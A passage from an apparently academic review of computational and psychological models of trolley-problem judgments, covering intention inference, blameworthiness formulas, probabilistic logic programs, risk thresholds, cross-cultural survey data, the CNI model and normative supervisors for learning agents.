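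Because the model compares whole plans, it can account for a first step that looks harmful on its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues described a track with one person on the main line, five on a side track, and an empty second side track that branches off before the five. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which makes sense only if the agent also intends to throw the second switch and save everybody. The researchers expected people to find the first step permissible but did not test this.

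The observer must also allow for agents with unusual desires. In the fitted model, there is a 10% chance that the agent wants as many people dead as possible. Otherwise, there is a separate 5% chance for each track that she wants the people on it dead. Random factors make her value some people more than others, so even a well-meaning agent sometimes saves the smaller group. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each kind of agent by the chance that such an agent would throw the switch.

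The table shows this calculation for Switch and for the reverse case, where one person is on the main track and five are on the side track. It uses the published parameters and ignores the model's small penalty for throwing a switch.

| What the agent wants | Prior | Throws, to save five and kill one | Throws, to save one and kill five |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone to live | 0.812 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| only those on the side track dead | 0.043 | 1 | 1 |
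| everyone dead | 0.102 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| only those on the main track dead | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chance that somebody who threw the switch intended harm** | | **0.08** | **0.49** |

The model then combines this chance, *P*, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, *d*:

- intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(7(*P* − 0.3)))
- outcome score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*))
- predicted approval = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × outcome score

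For Switch, *P* is 0.08 and *d* is 4. The intention score is 0.82 and the outcome score is 0.77, so the model predicts that about 81% of people will approve. For the reverse case, it predicts about 22%.

### What the fit shows

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each story, a man called Hank had thrown a switch. The tracks held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether he probably valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

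People approved more when Hank saved more lives and killed fewer. They approved less when he killed his brother than when he killed a stranger to save the same number of lives. In every combination, they thought it more likely that he acted to save people than to kill them. They most often inferred an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track.

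The model's predictions correlated with the participants' averages at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The researchers list five adjustable parameters, and the scoring formulas contain four more constants. A version with only three adjustable parameters still reached 0.95. The researchers calculated the correlation on the same cases they used to set the parameters, and they did not report predictions for new cases.

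All 11 combinations used the layout of Switch, where the victim's body contributes nothing to the rescue. The experiment therefore varied how likely it was that Hank wished somebody dead, but not whether he used anybody as a means. The researchers didn't test Loop or Footbridge. For Loop, they noted that earlier studies had found lower approval than for Switch, as the model predicts.

The published numbers are enough to predict approval in those cases. In Loop, the agent certainly intends to hit the man. If an intended hit counts as intended harm, *P* is 1 and predicted approval is 16%. If only an intended death counts, the prediction is 81%, the same as for Switch. Neither is close to the 56% in the web study. Footbridge has the same structure of means and ends as Loop, so on the first reading the model would predict 16% for it too, which is close to the actual 11%. A single weight for intention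 cannot produce the actual results for both Loop and Footbridge, so the model would need another feature, such as personal force, to separate them.

When the agent certainly intends harm, the formula also caps predicted approval at about 21%, however many people the act saves, because the intention score is almost zero and the outcome score can add at most 0.2. This makes the weighted sum closer to an absolute constraint than to the numerical penalty described earlier.

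The model predicts one percentage for everybody and does not explain why particular people disagree. They may disagree because their motives differ. Sun (2013), in *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks*, took motivation as the starting point for models of moral judgment in CLARION, a general model of the mind that combines explicit rules with implicit processes. On this approach, two people could agree about what Hank did and why but reach different verdicts because different things matter to them.

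### Degrees of blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguished between how much an agent is to blame for an outcome and whether the agent intended it. It used causal networks like HERA's and added probabilities.

To find an agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, one compares the act with each alternative. The basic quantity is the difference that the act makes:

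δ = probability of the outcome after the act − probability after the alternative

If the difference is negative, it counts as zero. The formula then makes an allowance for alternatives that would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available act. When *N* is large, costs excuse the agent very little. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

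In their numerical example, six people will die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he does nothing, δ is 1 − 1 = 0 for each of the five, so he bears no blame for their deaths. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If he would lose no utility by pulling the lever, his blameworthiness for that death is 0.8. If he would lose 3 units of utility and *N* is 10, it falls to 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56.

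Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can judge an agent by the probabilities it should have had instead of its own. They would judge a doctor this way if he sincerely believed that a drug was safe but hadn't read the warnings about it. This deals with a gap in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions, which an agent with careless beliefs could satisfy.

In Switch, an agent who pulls the lever has a blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death, and an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 1 for the five deaths if pulling the lever is no burden. The definition does not distinguish between doing and allowing harm. The researchers acknowledged that many people would not blame an agent who killed one person instead of five, but would call the agent "responsible" for the death.

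The definition also gives odd results for victims who would have died anyway. In HERA's case of the sinking boat, the crew would bear no blame for the death of the man they throw overboard, because he would otherwise drown. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted a similar result for a poisoner called Jones. Jones intended to kill his victim and did, but his blameworthiness is zero if another man would certainly have persuaded him to shoot the victim had he not used poison.

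To test whether an agent intends an outcome, they suppose that it will happen whatever he does. Roughly, he intends it if some other act would then be at least as good for him. In Loop, if the trolley is certain to hit the man, the five are safe and the agent has no reason to pull the lever, so he intends the hit. If only the man's death is certain, the trolley still threatens the five and the agent still has a reason to pull the lever, so he does not intend the death.

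This result requires separate variables for the hit and the death. If the network contains only the death, and the death is what stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought this network suitable for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the hit. That is a reasonable criterion for describing a person's mind but a poor one for restraining a machine, because a machine with a less detailed model of the world would have different intentions.

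They did not combine causation, blameworthiness and intention into one verdict, because it was unclear how people combine them. Their definitions therefore cannot determine whether pushing the man in Footbridge is permissible, but they can supply graded inputs to a rule that does.

### Uncertain trolley cases in logic programs

ACORDA's programs assumed that the five would certainly die if nobody acted. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira dropped this assumption in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* by combining the same style of program with P-log, a logic-programming language for probabilities.

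In their version of Switch, the five people on the track may help each other off. Each has a 0.6 probability of getting help. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still has a 0.4 probability of dying. Each person's probability of dying is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the probability that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54. This is less than the one certain death that throwing the switch would cause, so the program does not throw it. If the probability of dying despite help rises to 0.6, the result is 1.27, and the program throws the switch.

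The program shows how a verdict can depend on a probability, but it compares the wrong numbers. It counts only the outcome in which all five die and leaves out those in which one to four die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, not 0.54. Even if help always saved people, the 40% who get none would still die, so the expected number of deaths would be two. A program that minimised expected deaths would throw the switch at every value of the probability that Han and colleagues varied.

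They also changed Footbridge. Ian can shove a man off the bridge, hoping he will land near a switch, survive and use it to send the trolley onto an empty track. The man might instead fall on the side track and be killed, and if he survives, he might take revenge on Ian. The program gives revenge a utility of −10, as bad as ten deaths, and chooses the option with the higher expected utility.

| Lands near the switch | Dies if he lands there | Survivor takes revenge | Watch | Shove | Choice |
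|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1% | −0.84 | −0.76 | shove |
| 70% | 50% | 20% | −0.84 | −1.42 | watch |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | −0.84 | −1.80 | watch |

Because of the last two rows, making the fall safer for the man oddly makes the program less likely to shove him, since he is more likely to survive and take revenge. The utilities also leave out his death if he lands near the switch and the fall kills him.

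Han and colleagues argue that double effect forbids this shove because Ian uses the man as a means, while triple effect permits it because Ian hopes the man will survive. The program for this case encodes neither principle. It has no integrity constraint against intended harm, so it chooses by expected utility alone, and Ian's own safety can determine the choice.

In another example, a man has died on the track, and a jury has to decide whether Ian, who was on the bridge, shoved him on purpose. Nobody saw what happened. The program takes into account whether Ian was running and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict if the probability of an intentional shove is above 95%, a not-guilty verdict if it is below 60%, and no verdict in between.

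| Evidence | Chance that he shoved the man on purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| running on a slippery bridge | 5% | not guilty |
| slippery bridge, nothing known about running | 29% | not guilty |
| dry bridge, nothing known about running | 79% | none |
| not running, dry bridge | 97% | guilty |

This is a cut-off on the probability that somebody has broken a rule. Cut-offs can give inconsistent results when one combines cases. Suppose the jury tries two unrelated defendants, each guilty with a probability of 96%. It convicts both, although the probability that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is too low to convict a single defendant.

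### Absolute constraints under risk

An agent who must choose before knowing the outcome cannot simply aim for the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. It is sensible to prescribe drug A, even though it is certainly not the best drug for the patient.

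A ban on killing would also steer the doctor to drug A. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argued that risk causes trouble for such bans in other cases. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose or by accident. Suppose an absolute constraint forbids killing an innocent person but allows killing a deliberate attacker. The constraint then needs a rule for cases where nobody is sure whether the person is innocent or a deliberate attacker.

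An integrity constraint that forbids any act with some chance of killing an innocent person forbids almost everything, including every car journey. A program with such a constraint would usually have no answer set, because waiting can also be fatal. If the constraint applies only when the killing is certain, it almost never applies, since even a gunman at close range may miss.

The natural compromise is a cut-off, which might forbid any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes are each about to bury ten people in an avalanche. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the evidence about one is independent of the evidence about the other.

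| Decision | Chance of killing at least one innocent person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| shoot only the first skier | 4% | allowed |
| shoot only the second skier | 4% | allowed |
| shoot both | 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% | forbidden |

Each shot is allowed on its own, but shooting both skiers is not. If saving ten people makes each allowed shot a duty, the agent ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both. A programmer faces the same problem when deciding what a filter should check. A machine that checks one action at a time shoots both skiers. If it checks the whole plan instead, it shoots only one and lets ten people die on the other slope, although nothing about the slopes gives it a reason to choose between them.

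If only the risk of the whole plan matters, the verdict on an act depends on the risks the agent has already taken, and somebody has to decide where a plan begins and ends. Suppose each car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. A driver's total risk passes 5% after about 51,000 journeys, or two a day for 70 years. With a 5% limit, treating a lifetime as one plan would forbid the next journey, though it is no more dangerous than the first.

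In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses the related problem that a cut-off can give different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an act exposes six people to a 1% chance of death each. If the program checks the risk to each person, each risk is well below the 5% limit. If it checks the risk that somebody dies, that risk is nearly 6% and the act is forbidden. In a logic program, the result could depend on whether the programmer wrote `kills(A, X)` for a named person or `kills_someone(A)`.

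Another reply tries to derive the cut-off from a more basic principle. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of a ranking and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose shooting an innocent skier and letting a deliberate attacker kill ten people are equally wrong. Shooting the first skier then has a 96% chance of being right, and holding fire has 4%, so shooting dominates and the cut-off is one half. But an absolutist will probably rank killing the innocent as worse than letting people die. Holding fire is then certain to avoid the worst result, while shooting has the better chance of the best one, so neither option dominates.

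Deontologists could also weigh the risk. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that they have been slow to discuss uncertainty because decision theory superficially resembles consequentialist reasoning, and that decision theory's central tenets need not deter them. If he is right, a programmer can multiply a penalty for breaking a constraint by the probability of breaking it without adopting a consequentialist morality.

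This removes the conflict in the skier case. If each death carries a penalty of 1, and killing an innocent person adds a penalty *w*, shooting one skier has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.04*w*. Letting the avalanche happen has a penalty of 10, so the program shoots if *w* is below 225. For both skiers together, the penalties are 2 + 0.08*w* and 20, which give the same limit, so if the program permits each shooting separately, it also permits both together.

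A finite penalty means the constraint is no longer absolute, but an infinite one would bring back lexical priority's problem with tiny risks. With a *w* of 200, the program would shoot each of the two skiers, and it would also shoot a skier it knew was innocent if that would save 202 people.

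## 2013–2026: Larger human studies and what a match with them shows

Researchers who compared their programs with people mostly used a few trolley cases and one or two surveys. Psychologists have since pooled about a hundred studies of means and side effects, put trolley cases to tens of thousands of people around the world, and found ways to separate the reasons someone might refuse to push the man. The rule that best matches the older verdicts can rank last when tested against the newer ones.

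### Means and side effects in 101 studies

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Each study compared judgments of a bad outcome brought about as a means with judgments of a similar outcome brought about as a side effect. The studies recorded answers in different ways, so Feltz and May ran three analyses. They also split the studies by whether the case with harm as a means involved bodily contact, such as a push.

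| How participants answered | Studies | Overall gap | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, different people for each case | 40 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, same people for both cases | 31 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Yes or no | 30 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 0.78 |

The first two rows are in standardised units, and the last gives logarithms of odds ratios. The last row uses 1.97 where the paper prints 2.97, because 2.97 lies outside the paper's own confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45 and the paper's other statistics fit 1.97. If 72% of people accept a harm when it is a side effect, the last row implies that about 54% accept the same harm when it is a means without contact, and about 26% when it is a means with contact.

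Feltz and May concluded that the distinction is real but that contact accounts for most of its apparent strength. Contact occurred only in the cases where harm was a means, so their comparison cannot show whether contact widened the gap by reinforcing the effect of harm being a means or by making any harm look worse.

Researchers have considered several explanations. Greene thinks that people have a mental alarm for typical acts of violence, in which force, action and harm as a means form a single pattern. But harm as a means still has a small effect without contact, and some studies found the effect for damaged property, which a rule about battery would not cover. For example, people object more to using somebody's rare book to divert a bleach spill from five other books than to saving the five by diverting the spill so that it ruins one book.

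Contact might also matter only because it helps people notice that a harm is a means. If so, a program with a rule against harm as a means could state people's principle correctly and still mispredict their answers in cases without contact, because it applies the rule to every harm its programmer has encoded as a means.

Feltz and May also list four studies of Loop, in which 48%, 56%, 77% and 89% of participants approved of turning the trolley. In the last two, just as many participants approved in Man-in-front, so the distinction made no difference. Only one of the four studies supports the majority verdict that ACORDA's programmers tried to reproduce.

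### Three cases in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving self-driving cars. In a separate "classic" mode, visitors saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and chose what a man in blue should do. On average across the countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order of support in every country.

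Most of this research assumes that people reject the push, and the figure for Footbridge conflicts with that assumption. Responses to Footbridge also varied more between countries than the gap between Switch and Loop did, so whether a majority approves of the push almost certainly depends on the country.

The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more readily. The wording also differed from that of the 2007 web study, where 11% approved of the push. Asking what somebody *should* do forces a choice, whereas someone asked whether an act is permissible may think both options are.

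The order of the three cases is therefore better established than the percentages. Awad and colleagues argued that such a universal pattern probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* accepts the pattern but objects that Awad's team gave no evidence for this explanation.

### Personal force in 45 countries

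Awad and colleagues' cases cannot isolate the effect of personal force, because Footbridge differs from Loop in several ways. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the 2009 experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Following an analysis plan they had registered in advance, they excluded people for reasons that included failing an attention check, finding the material confusing and already knowing such dilemmas. These exclusions removed 80.6% of the sample from the main analysis.

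The table gives their results for the trolley stories on a nine-point scale. The last column shows how much further ratings fell when the agent used personal force as well as harming someone as a means.

| Group of countries | Drop due to personal force | Participants in the combined test | Extra drop when force and means combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 323 | −0.11 (inconclusive) |
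| Southern | 1.10 | 690 | 1.00 (inconclusive) |
| Western | 0.59 | 2,971 | 1.23 (strong evidence) |

The Western figure is very close to the 1.27 points in the original experiment. The Eastern and Southern samples were too small to be conclusive, since the plan called for 1,800 participants in each group. The Southern evidence became strong when Bago and colleagues included people who knew the dilemmas, and the Eastern evidence became strong when they excluded no one. In the parallel speedboat stories, the evidence outside Western countries stayed inconclusive under every exclusion rule. The speedboat story was written for Americans, and more participants in the Eastern and Southern groups reported confusion.

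Personal force on its own lowered ratings in all three groups and both sets of stories, so rules that ignore it, such as HERA's, leave out a factor that affects judgments. But the effect is only about a point on a nine-point scale.

Bago and colleagues expected both features to matter more in collectivist cultures, but their planned analysis found no good evidence of this. They also compared Switch with a version in which a switch drops the man through a trap door, and found strong evidence in every group that people object to harming someone as a means. But the two cases also differ in whether the agent acts on the trolley or on the victim, so Waldmann and Dieterich's account predicts the same result.

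### Why people refuse

None of these studies shows that a person who refuses is following a moral rule. The person may dislike taking any action, or care little about the five. Social pressure could also play a part. Awad and colleagues found more refusals in countries where people have few chances to form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. Earlier studies had found that people trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice, so endorsing it may be riskier where friends are hard to replace.

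Approval of these sacrifices is just as ambiguous. Psychopathic people approve more often, probably because they mind causing harm less. In Bago and colleagues' data, approval correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a general willingness to harm some people to benefit others, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to harm. They paired each dilemma like Footbridge with a version in which the harm achieves too little to be worth it, as if the push would only spare five people a bruise. A person who cares only about outcomes refuses the pointless harm and accepts the useful one, while a person who rejects all harm refuses both. In the equations, *U* is the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and *D* is the probability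 that aversion to harm decides it when outcomes do not:

- refusals of pointless harm = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- refusals of useful harm = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Suppose a group refuses pointless harm 84% of the time and useful harm 64% of the time. Then *U* = 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.20, and *D* = 0.64 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.80.

These numbers could also help explain how personal force affects moral judgments. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* compares a driver who swerves into an old lady with one who swerves into a scaffold that collapses on her. People may object more to hitting her directly because it makes them more averse to the harm, less concerned for the people saved, or both. ACORDA models the first possibility by adding a prohibition, whereas MoralDM was meant to model the second by giving less weight to the number of people saved.

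### Separating norms from inaction

Process dissociation still cannot distinguish a person who objects to harm from one who prefers to do nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate the difference with a man who is about to fall off the footbridge. His body would stop the trolley, but the agent could grab his arm and save him. A person who follows a norm of protecting him refuses to push him in the original case and grabs his arm in this one. A person who prefers inaction also refuses to push him but does not grab his arm.

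Gawronski and his colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to measure three tendencies separately: sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). Each story has four versions. In two versions of one story, a hospital director can stop a virus with a drug that will kill a student volunteer. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two, the student will die of the virus unless the director lets her leave quarantine to be treated at home, which may spread the deadly virus in one version and the mild one in the other.

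The model assumes that consequences decide an answer with probability *C*. If they do not, norms decide it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability *I*. *R* is the probability that neither decides and the person acts, so *R* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The table applies the equations to two invented groups. Group A has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.6, and group B has *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.8.

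| Version of the story | Probability of acting | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | *C* + *R* | 36% | 36% |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | *R* | 16% | 16% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* | 76% | 36% |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − *C*)*N* + *R* | 56% | 16% |

A researcher calculates *C*, *N* and *I* from the percentages. For group A, the first two rows give *C* = 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2. The second and fourth rows give *N* = (0.56 − 0.16) / 0.8 = 0.5, and *I* then follows from *R*. Real answers seldom fit exactly, so researchers choose the values that come closest.

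The footbridge dilemma has the form shown in the first row, where both groups refuse 64% of the time. In group A, norms account for 40 of those 64 percentage points and inaction for 24, while in group B norms account for none. Process dissociation gives both groups a *D* of 0.80. A program with a constraint against killing would match the majority in both groups, although group B has no such norm.

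Gawronski and Ng reanalysed answers from 702 Polish participants who had judged Switch and Footbridge as well as the newer stories. Sensitivity to consequences (*C*) predicted answers to Switch better than answers to Footbridge, and the reverse was true of sensitivity to norms (*N*). A preference for inaction (*I*) predicted refusals only in Footbridge. Some refusals to push may therefore reflect reluctance to act, though *I* is the least reliable of the three measures. When people retook the test a month later, their two scores correlated at only 0.41 for *I*, compared with 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*.

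Across several studies, people asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to inaction than people asked whether the act was acceptable. These two shifts can cancel out in an ordinary trolley case, which hides the difference between people's choices and their judgments.

### Objections to the CNI model

Jonathan Baron, whose work on omission bias informed MoralDM, and Geoffrey Goodwin criticised the CNI model in 2020. They argued that a bias towards harmful inaction helps to explain deontological answers and is not an alternative to them. Gawronski and Ng accept that one could call both *N* and *I* deontological, since a reluctance to act fits the maxim "first, do no harm". They keep the two separate because the same influence, such as the form of the question, can change them differently. The separation is useful to programmers whatever the labels, because a default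 of doing nothing and a ban on killing require different code.

Baron and Goodwin also argued that participants may not accept the norms and consequences that the researchers assign to a story. Somebody might let the student leave quarantine because he thinks doctors could easily contain the virus. Researchers using the model would attribute his answer to norms, although he was thinking about outcomes. The model's generally good fit does not rule this out, because he would give the same answer for either reason. Gawronski and Ng stress that the numbers describe patterns of answers and not mental processes, so a high *N* does not show that anybody consulted a rule.

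The model also uses one value of *N* for prohibitions and duties to help, which is a problem for anybody who thinks, like Foot, that the duty not to injure is stricter. A program that never kills as a means and otherwise minimises deaths would never push the man. It would save a falling man if that cost nobody else's life, but not if five others would die. Its rates of acting, in the order of the table, would be 0%, 0%, 100% and 0%. The first two rates require *C* to be 0 and the last two require it to be 1, so no values fit. The CNI model therefore cannot describe ACORDA's combination of a filter and a count of deaths, or a person who reasons that way.

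### Three rules and three sets of answers

Majority match does not reflect these differences, and changing the survey can reverse how it ranks rival rules. The table shows how three simple rules score on the six verdicts Mikhail reported, the four cases in the 2007 web study and the three in Awad and colleagues' study. The majorities in the last two columns come from the published percentages.

| Rule | Mikhail's six verdicts | 2007 web study | 42 countries |
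|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid harm as a means | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Forbid personal force | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Permit everything | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Each rule scores highest in one column. The rule against harm as a means loses its lead because majorities in both surveys accepted turning the trolley in Loop. "Permit everything" scores highest in the last column because average approval of the push was 51%. If it had been 49%, "permit everything" would have scored two and the rule against personal force three.

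One can avoid such jumps by counting how many people disagree with a rule. If a rule permits an act that 81% of people accept, 19% disagree with it. These are the averages over the cases in each survey:

| Rule | Disagreement in the 2007 web study | Disagreement in 42 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid harm as a means | 26.5% | 47.3% |
| Forbid personal force | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| Permit everything | 43.0% | 32.0% |

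The rule against personal force now does well in both surveys. No rule that answers only yes or no could score below 23.5% in the first survey or 32.0% in the second, because people disagree with each other.

A graded rule could do better. One that starts at 81% approval, subtracts 9 points if the harm is a means and subtracts another 21 for personal force reproduces the averages for the 42 countries exactly, but this proves nothing because three adjustable numbers are fitted to three results. A real test is to apply the same numbers to the web study, where the rule predicts 81% approval for Switch, 81% for Man-in-front, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. The actual figures were 89%, 72%, 56% and 11%. The rule's average error is about 18 points, smaller than that of any yes-or-no rule, but it overestimates approval of the push in Footbridge by 40 points.

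### Tests that could separate the rules

A stronger test would use cases that other people write after the programmers have fixed their rules. Rival rules should disagree on these cases, such as a push with a pole or a volunteer who asks to be pushed. Researchers already have the materials for this. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 published dilemmas so that they differ systematically in personal force, intention, who benefits and whether the harm was avoidable, and found that all four features affected judgments. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a program that generates dilemmas for testing AI models. It varies personal force, intention and self-interest independently, giving eight versions of each dilemma.

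The people who translate the stories into facts and rules should not know the verdicts, because the wording of a single causal rule can decide the result. Two people could encode each story separately and report how often they agree. Feltz and May did something similar when they sorted their studies by contact, and agreed on 95%.

Researchers should also compare any score with those of simple baselines, such as permitting everything, always doing nothing, minimising deaths or judging by a single feature. They should make the same comparison for a program that predicts percentages, on cases that its programmers did not use to set its parameters.

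Researchers should also check whether individuals follow the rule. If 56% of people accept Loop, every person might be unsure, or the sample might contain two groups with firm, opposite principles. Awad and colleagues' public data could help, because each participant answered all three cases. Somebody who forbids harm as a means would act only in Switch, and somebody who forbids personal force would act in Switch and Loop. Counting these patterns would show how many people each rule describes.

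Three of the systems described so far came with a comparison to people's answers that one can judge by these standards:

| Test | ACORDA | MoralDM | Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases after fixing the rules | no | in part | no |
| Encoding without knowing the verdicts | no | in part | no |
| Simple baselines | no | apparently only coin tossing | only a reduced version of the model |
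| Graded fit | no | no | yes, on the cases used for fitting |
| Individual differences | no | in part | no |

MoralDM gets its partial credits because its analogy module judged cases missing from its library, its language system had a general vocabulary, and Dehghani separately analysed people who held a value sacred. But the researchers knew the cases in advance, encoded many by hand, and added the sacrifice rule after seeing the Iranian participants' answers. HERA, the P-log programs, and the programs by Berreby and colleagues and by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were not tested against participants' answers, so they pass none of these tests.

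### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Even a program that passed every test would only have predicted what people think. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers often forget this. A machine learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance on it. If the dataset records which option most people prefer in a dilemma, the benchmark measures agreement with those people, and a developer who calls a high score "ethical" is using survey data in place of moral facts. LaCroix worries particularly that companies could advertise a self-driving car as ethical because it scored well.

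He also thinks this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philosophers change one detail of a story after another until people's intuitions change, and then try to explain why. Their conclusions have the form "if your intuitions are such-and-such, then this explains them". In his view, a dilemma has no right answer by design, so it cannot show whether a machine answered correctly.

This last claim is too strong for the trolley cases. Foot and Thomson thought that most of their cases had clear answers, and the puzzle was to find a principle that yields all of those answers. But LaCroix's main objection doesn't depend on that claim. Thomson later changed her mind about Switch, and she could not have learned from a survey whether she was right to.

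LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, in which case social acceptability may be the closest measurable thing to ethics. He accepts that the survey data would then be the right tool, but answers that many researchers still present their results as measuring more than social acceptability.

His own account of dilemmas allows their use in testing descriptive models. A program meant to explain people's intuitions should predict their answers, and a wrong prediction counts against it whether or not those answers are right. Dilemmas can also show whether a program implements a doctrine correctly, as in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations.

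The study of generated dilemmas by Yang and colleagues shows how easily measuring a model's choices can mix with judging them. They varied the number of lives at stake and recorded how often six AI models from 2024 and 2025 chose to act. When one model, LLaMA-3.2-90B, read the dilemmas as text, its probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the sacrifice saved more lives. When it saw them as images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. These results measure the model's sensitivity to the number of lives saved, without assuming which choices are right. Yang and colleagues also call the rising curve "rational", but a defender of an absolute constraint against such sacrifices would consider a flat line at zero correct.

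## 2020–2026: Ranked prohibitions for learning agents and language models

Programmers wrote the moral rules of nearly all the systems described so far, so they could add a prohibition as one more rule. Many newer machines learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. A programmer cannot add a line to a learned policy that forbids pushing anybody. Researchers have therefore checked the policy's choices from outside, put norms into the reward or, with language models, stated the norms in the prompt.

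### A supervisor for a learned policy

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues took the first approach in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their supervisor is a separate program that runs while the agent acts. It records events, uses a theorem prover to check which actions comply with a list of norms, and restricts the agent accordingly. The agent otherwise behaves as it has learned to. They tested the supervisor on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts although eating them earns points.

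The prover works in defeasible deontic logic, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes. Applied to Footbridge, the rules could look like this:

```
push           ->  harms(man)
harms(man)     =>  forbidden(push)
consents(man)  ~>  permitted(push)
```

The arrow `->` marks a strict rule, which has no exceptions. The arrow `=>` marks a defeasible rule, which holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. The last line is a defeater, which blocks the prohibition if the man consents but can't be used to derive a conclusion. It has the same effect as `not consents(X)` in the small answer set program for Footbridge, but a programmer can add an exception this way without rewriting the rule it limits.

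Because the norms are separate from the policy, a programmer can change them without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues also wanted the supervisor to handle situations in which no action complies with the norms. A plain filter fails in those situations, as it did for Foot's tram driver, so the agent needs a ranking of the norms by importance.

### Norms in order of force

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, ranked the norms explicitly. They call a ranked list of norms a Morality Chain. Each norm has four parts:

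- a **signature**, which names what the norm is about, such as harming somebody by a push
- an **adherence function**, which measures from 0 to 1 how far a policy shows that pattern
- a **force**, a whole number that fixes the norm's place in the ranking
- a **modality**, which makes the pattern either prescribed or prohibited.

The name "adherence function" is slightly misleading for a prohibition, because the function measures how often the prohibited pattern occurs. If a policy leads to a harmful push in 30% of runs, the function returns 0.3 and the policy scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on the norm. For a prescribed pattern, the score is the function's value.

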